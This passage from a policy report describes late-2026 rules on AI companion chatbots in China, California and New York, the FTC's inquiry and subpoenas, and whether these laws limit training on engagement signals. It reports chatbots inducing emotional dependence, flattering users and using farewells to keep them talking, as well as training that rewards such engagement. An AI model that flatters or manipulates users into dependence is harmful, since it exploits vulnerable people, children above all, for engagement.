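China's rules, which took effect on 15 July 2026, apply to adults as well. They cover services that imitate a human personality to provide continuing emotional interaction, but not work assistants or services that answer factual questions. According to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026), providers may not cater excessively to users, induce emotional dependence or addiction, or damage users' relationships with other people. They also may not offer virtual partners or family members to minors.

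Providers must send reminders to users who show signs of dependence, including one after every two hours of continuous use. When someone asks to leave, the service must stop promptly and may not keep them talking, which would make most of the farewells in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment illegal. Providers must also give notice before they close a service, when possible, though this might not cover an update that changes a companion's personality.

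The fines are small, at about $1,500 to $15,000 for serious cases and up to $30,000 when someone's life or health has suffered. The power to suspend a service is likely to worry companies more.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has so far only gathered information. In September 2025 it ordered seven companies to answer questions about their chatbots, including how they make money from engagement and how they test for harm to children (Loeb & Loeb, *FTC issues orders to companies providing AI chatbots*). MLex (2026) reported in June that the FTC's study was still forthcoming and that the agency's chairman had signalled a cautious approach to enforcement. Such studies often take years (DLA Piper, 2025).

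The FTC has since opened a separate investigation into possible consumer protection violations. It subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in October, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). That month, eight states sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had harmed children and deceived adults.

### Whether the laws reach training

None of these measures bans a company from training on thumbs, hearts or return visits.

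| Measure | Status in early December 2026 | Main protection | Limit on training |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 243 | In force | Disclosure and crisis procedures for all users; extra rules for minors | None |
| California SB 1119 | Signed; most duties start July 2027 | Restricted behaviour, memory and time for children | Restricts what operators may do with children's personal information |
| New York's 2025 law | In force | Reminders and crisis procedures for all users | None |
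| New York's 2026 law | Signed; starts January 2027 | Twelve banned features for minors | None directly, but courts can order the destruction of some algorithms |
| China's interim measures | In force | Ban on inducing dependence; reminders and easy exit | Separate consent to train on sensitive personal information |
| FTC inquiry | Report forthcoming as of June 2026 | None yet | None |

China comes closest to requiring consent before companies train chatbots on users' interactions. According to *China proposes new rules to govern human-like AI* (Rahmat Lim & Partners, 2026), the draft rule would have required consent for any record of those interactions. The final rule requires it only for sensitive personal information, which would probably include a confession of depression but not a press of the regenerate button. MiniMax could therefore keep training its companion apps on how long people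 use them, as long as the apps didn't induce dependence.

California's limit applies only to children. An operator may use a child's personal information only as far as necessary to provide or maintain the service the child asked for, to protect safety or to comply with the law. A company could argue that training on children's reactions helps to maintain the service, and a court would have to decide whether the training is necessary. In New York, a court can order a company to destroy unlawfully obtained data and any algorithm trained on it. This penalty could be severe, but a company that obtained its data lawfully would not face it, whatever behavior it rewarded in training.

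Legislators have practical reasons to regulate a chatbot's replies instead of the rewards used to train it. A prosecutor can read a reply, but a reward is hard to find in a company's code, and a ban on training wouldn't cover A/B tests. Rules about replies can still influence training. A company that risks a $25,000 penalty for flattering a child has a reason to train its chatbot not to flatter, even if users respond to flattery with hearts.

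American adults get much less protection from these laws. For adults, the chatbot laws in California and New York mostly require disclosure, reminders and crisis procedures, which wouldn't have prevented the ChatGPT update of April 2025. Requiring companies to disclose which user signals they train on, and how heavily they weight them, would be easier to enforce than banning such training. It would expose some trade secrets but let outside researchers compare what a company rewards with how its chatbot behaves.
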